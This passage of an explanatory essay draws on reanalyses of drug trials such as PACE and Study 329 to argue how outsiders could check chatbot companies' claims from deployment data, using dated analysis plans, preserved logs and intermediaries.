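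Researchers can also be too quick to call critics hostile. In 2013 the investigators of PACE, a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, reported that 22% of patients had recovered with either cognitive behavioural therapy or gradually increasing exercise. Their university resisted a patient's request for the data until a tribunal ordered their release in 2016. Carolyn Wilshire and colleagues (2017) then applied the definition of recovery in the trial's original protocol and found recovery rates of 7% for the therapy and 4% for exercise. The investigators replied that they had changed the definition before analysing the results and that no single definition is correct. Both points may be true, but readers needed to know how much the change affected the recovery rates, and they could find out only because a critic kept pressing for the data.

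The motives of the people who do a reanalysis are therefore a poor guide to its quality. Two members of the Study 329 team had financial ties to lawsuits over GSK's drug. Healy had been an expert witness for people suing the company, and Jureidini had been a paid expert for a law firm in a class action. The team dealt with this by giving GSK its plan before receiving the records, following the company's own protocol, and coding harms without knowing which drug each patient had taken. It also published a 61-page record of its steps, along with detailed data tables and code for others to examine.

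The original authors countered that there was no agreed method for such a reanalysis, so nobody could claim to have got it right. Healy accepted this and argued that it was the reason to make trial data available to everyone.

Several precautions don't depend on trusting the analyst. The most useful is a dated plan that lists every analysis, because readers can then check whether the analyst reported all of them. A body that both sides fund can choose the analysts, as in the Six Cities case, and a second team can test whether the result depends on the first team's choices. The original researchers should be able to publish a reply alongside the reanalysis, but not to delay it. A company that fears a hostile reanalysis can reasonably ask for all of these precautions, but that fear doesn't justify refusing everyone access to the data.

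### From drug trials to deployment data

Reanalysis in medicine relies on institutions that technology companies mostly lack.

| What reanalysts used | In drug trials | In deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| A plan from before the results | Protocol | Rarely public, though staff may write one for a live experiment |
| A list of all studies | Public registries | None |
| A full copy outside the company | Regulators' files | Usually none |
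| A fixed set of records | The trial closes and the data stay the same | Users delete conversations and staff change the logs |
| A fixed product | The same drug for decades | New versions every few months |

The missing plan matters most. Le Noury and colleagues needed the protocol to show that four outcomes were additions. If a chatbot company publishes one favourable measure from a live experiment, an outsider without the plan can't tell whether the staff had intended to use that measure. Many companies write down an experiment's main measure before they start it. A dated copy of that document would serve much the same purpose as a protocol, and the company could release it without revealing anything about users.

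Delay would be a bigger problem for chatbots than it was for drugs. Waits of two to four years were already a problem for paroxetine and Tamiflu, but doctors were still prescribing both drugs afterwards. After four years, findings about a chatbot would describe a product that nobody could use any more. A company would have to preserve the relevant records, the model and the labelling tool when it makes a claim, so that a later team could check the version the claim was about.

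Deployment data also contains much more to read than trial records do. The researchers who reanalysed Study 329 needed about a thousand hours to read the forms of 93 patients, so nobody could read a million conversations that way. Language models can read them, but someone then has to measure how often the models mislabel a conversation.

Other parts of the medical experience apply easily to chatbot companies. Relabelling existing records changed the assessment of paroxetine's harms more than any new record did, so an outsider with limited time at a company should start with the labelling guide and a sample of labelled conversations. An intermediary like the Health Effects Institute could hold confidential chats just as the institute held health records. Yale's arrangement with Medtronic would also need little change. The company would pay a university, which would pick two teams to reanalyse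 the data.

The sepsis model is the closest match to today's AI products because it was software whose maker updated it and published its own accuracy figures. Michigan didn't need Epic's development data because it had its own patients' records and outcomes. Schools, clinics and employers that provide a chatbot may be in a similar position if their contracts let them keep the logs. They could label a sample and compare the results with the vendor's claim, although, like Michigan, they would learn mainly about their own users.
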